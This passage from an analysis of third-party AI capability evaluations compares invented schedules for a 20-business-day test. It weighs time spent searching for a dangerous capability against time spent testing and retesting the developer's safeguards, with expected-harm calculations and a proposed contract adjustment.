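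But if the two evaluators use the same methods and miss the same things, their combined chance of finding a problem is only one-third, and expected harm rises to 13.3. A second evaluator is therefore useful mainly if it searches differently. Competition could also offset the temptation to relax, because an evaluator would not want a rival to find something it had missed. However, developers would have to support two teams, both staffed from the same small pool of experts.

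### Four weeks under two designs

The table below compares three invented schedules for an evaluation that lasts 20 business days. In the first, the developer offers a filter on day 9, and the evaluator stops searching for the capability and starts testing the filter. The second commits in advance to 12 days of searching for the capability, and the third reserves three days to retest a fix. The last two rows assume a 20% chance that the model has the capability and, if it does, a 6% chance of finding it on each day of searching.

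| Stage | Early safeguard, no protection for the search | Fixed test plan | Reserved retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up access | Days 1–2 | Days 1–2 | Days 1–2 |
| Search for the capability | Days 3–8 | Days 3–14 | Days 3–11 |
| Discuss safeguards | Day 9 | Day 15 | Day 12 |
| Test the safeguard | Days 10–15 | Days 16–17 | Days 16–18 |
| Draft the report | Days 16–18 | Days 18–19 | Days 13–15, while the developer installs the fix |
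| Developer's comments and final changes | Days 19–20 | Day 20 | Days 19–20 |
| Chance of finding the capability if present | 31% | 52% | 43% |
| Chance it is present after a clean search | 15% | 11% | 13% |

Evaluators find the most under the fixed plan, but it leaves little time for the safeguard. Two days of testing might show that a fix has failed, but the developer could not repair it and have it retested before day 20. The reserved retest makes each finding more useful, though evaluators find somewhat less.

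To compare the two designs, suppose the developer adds a safeguard only after a finding. A working safeguard removes 80 of the 100 units of harm, a failed one removes none, and a retest always leads to a successful repair. If half of all safeguards fail at first, expected harm is 15.8 units under the fixed plan and 13.2 with the reserved retest. The fixed plan does better only if a safeguard has more than about an 81% chance of working the first time.

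The contract could reduce this conflict by letting the evaluator spend unused retest days searching. The evaluator would then search for 12 days, as under the fixed plan, if it had found nothing to retest by day 11. A finding in the last few days would still come too late for a proper retest, and an evaluator busy retesting one fix would have less time to look for a second capability.

Keeping all 12 search days and a full retest would take 23 days, three more than the EU guideline. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra, too few even for the first schedule's six days of searching.
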